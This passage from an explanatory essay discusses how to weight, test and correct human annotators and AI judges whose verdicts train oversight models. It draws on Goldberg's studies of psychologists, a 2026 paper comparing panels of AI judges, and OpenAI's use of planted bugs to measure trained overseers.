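Instead of selecting records, a developer can give more weight to people with good track records. For judges who make independent mistakes on questions with two possible answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The better judge can outvote five of the weaker ones but not six.

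Estimating $p$ well takes many checked verdicts. After 100, the estimate for someone who is right 70 per cent of the time still has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Track records also may not carry over to new material. In Goldberg's study, the most accurate psychologist differed from one group of patients to another, even though the task stayed the same.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared panels of AI judges and reward models on four sets of labelled comparisons, and found that keeping only the most accurate judges could produce less accurate probabilities than keeping all of them. A weak judge can still add information if its mistakes differ from the others', but Li's method needs correct labels to work out how far to trust the panel.

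Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best judge without knowing the outcomes and didn't find one. A psychologist's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Choosing by agreement with the group was safe but didn't identify the best judge, since formulas copying psychologists who resembled the group did about as well as the group. Formulas copying those who differed from it did either much better or much worse, and Goldberg couldn't tell which from the ratings. A developer who weights annotators by agreement would therefore give less weight to the best teachers as well as the worst.

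A common compromise is to test annotators on questions with known answers and trust the best of them on the rest. This works if both kinds of question require the same skill, but someone who is excellent at spotting wrong totals may be no better than other annotators at judging which reply would comfort a grieving user.

### Recording what people got wrong

A record could also include both a mistake and its correction. The coat annotator might first choose the tidy Answer B, then learn that the right price is £54, and finally note that the error in B was adding the two discounts. A model could learn from this which kind of error people overlook and what would have revealed it. Deleting the record would lose this information, and so would keeping only the corrected verdict.

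The correction needs to explain the mistake. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved more when they were told how the cues related to the truth, but found no evidence that they improved more when they learned only the outcomes of their judgements. Someone who knows only that a hospital plan failed may invent a plausible reason for the failure, as the shoppers did for their choice of stockings, and a model would then learn the invented reason. Nobody seems to have tested whether oversight models learn more from corrections that explain the mistake than from correct records alone.

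When the correct answer never becomes known, a correction is only a second opinion. A reviewer who shares the annotator's taste for tidy layout will leave many wrong verdicts unchanged and may change some right ones. A reviewer with more time, better tools or different training is more likely to notice a shared error, and could supply something close to the clean labels that Li and Cai call for. But experts can still make the same mistake as each other, and extra time doesn't help with a question that nobody knows how to settle.

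Developers can also plant mistakes themselves, as OpenAI did when it paid programmers to insert bugs into code. They then know where each planted mistake is, even in work that is otherwise hard to check, and can measure whether a trained overseer finds more of them than the annotators who taught it. But people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of, so an overseer could pass this test and still miss the kinds that all its teachers overlook.
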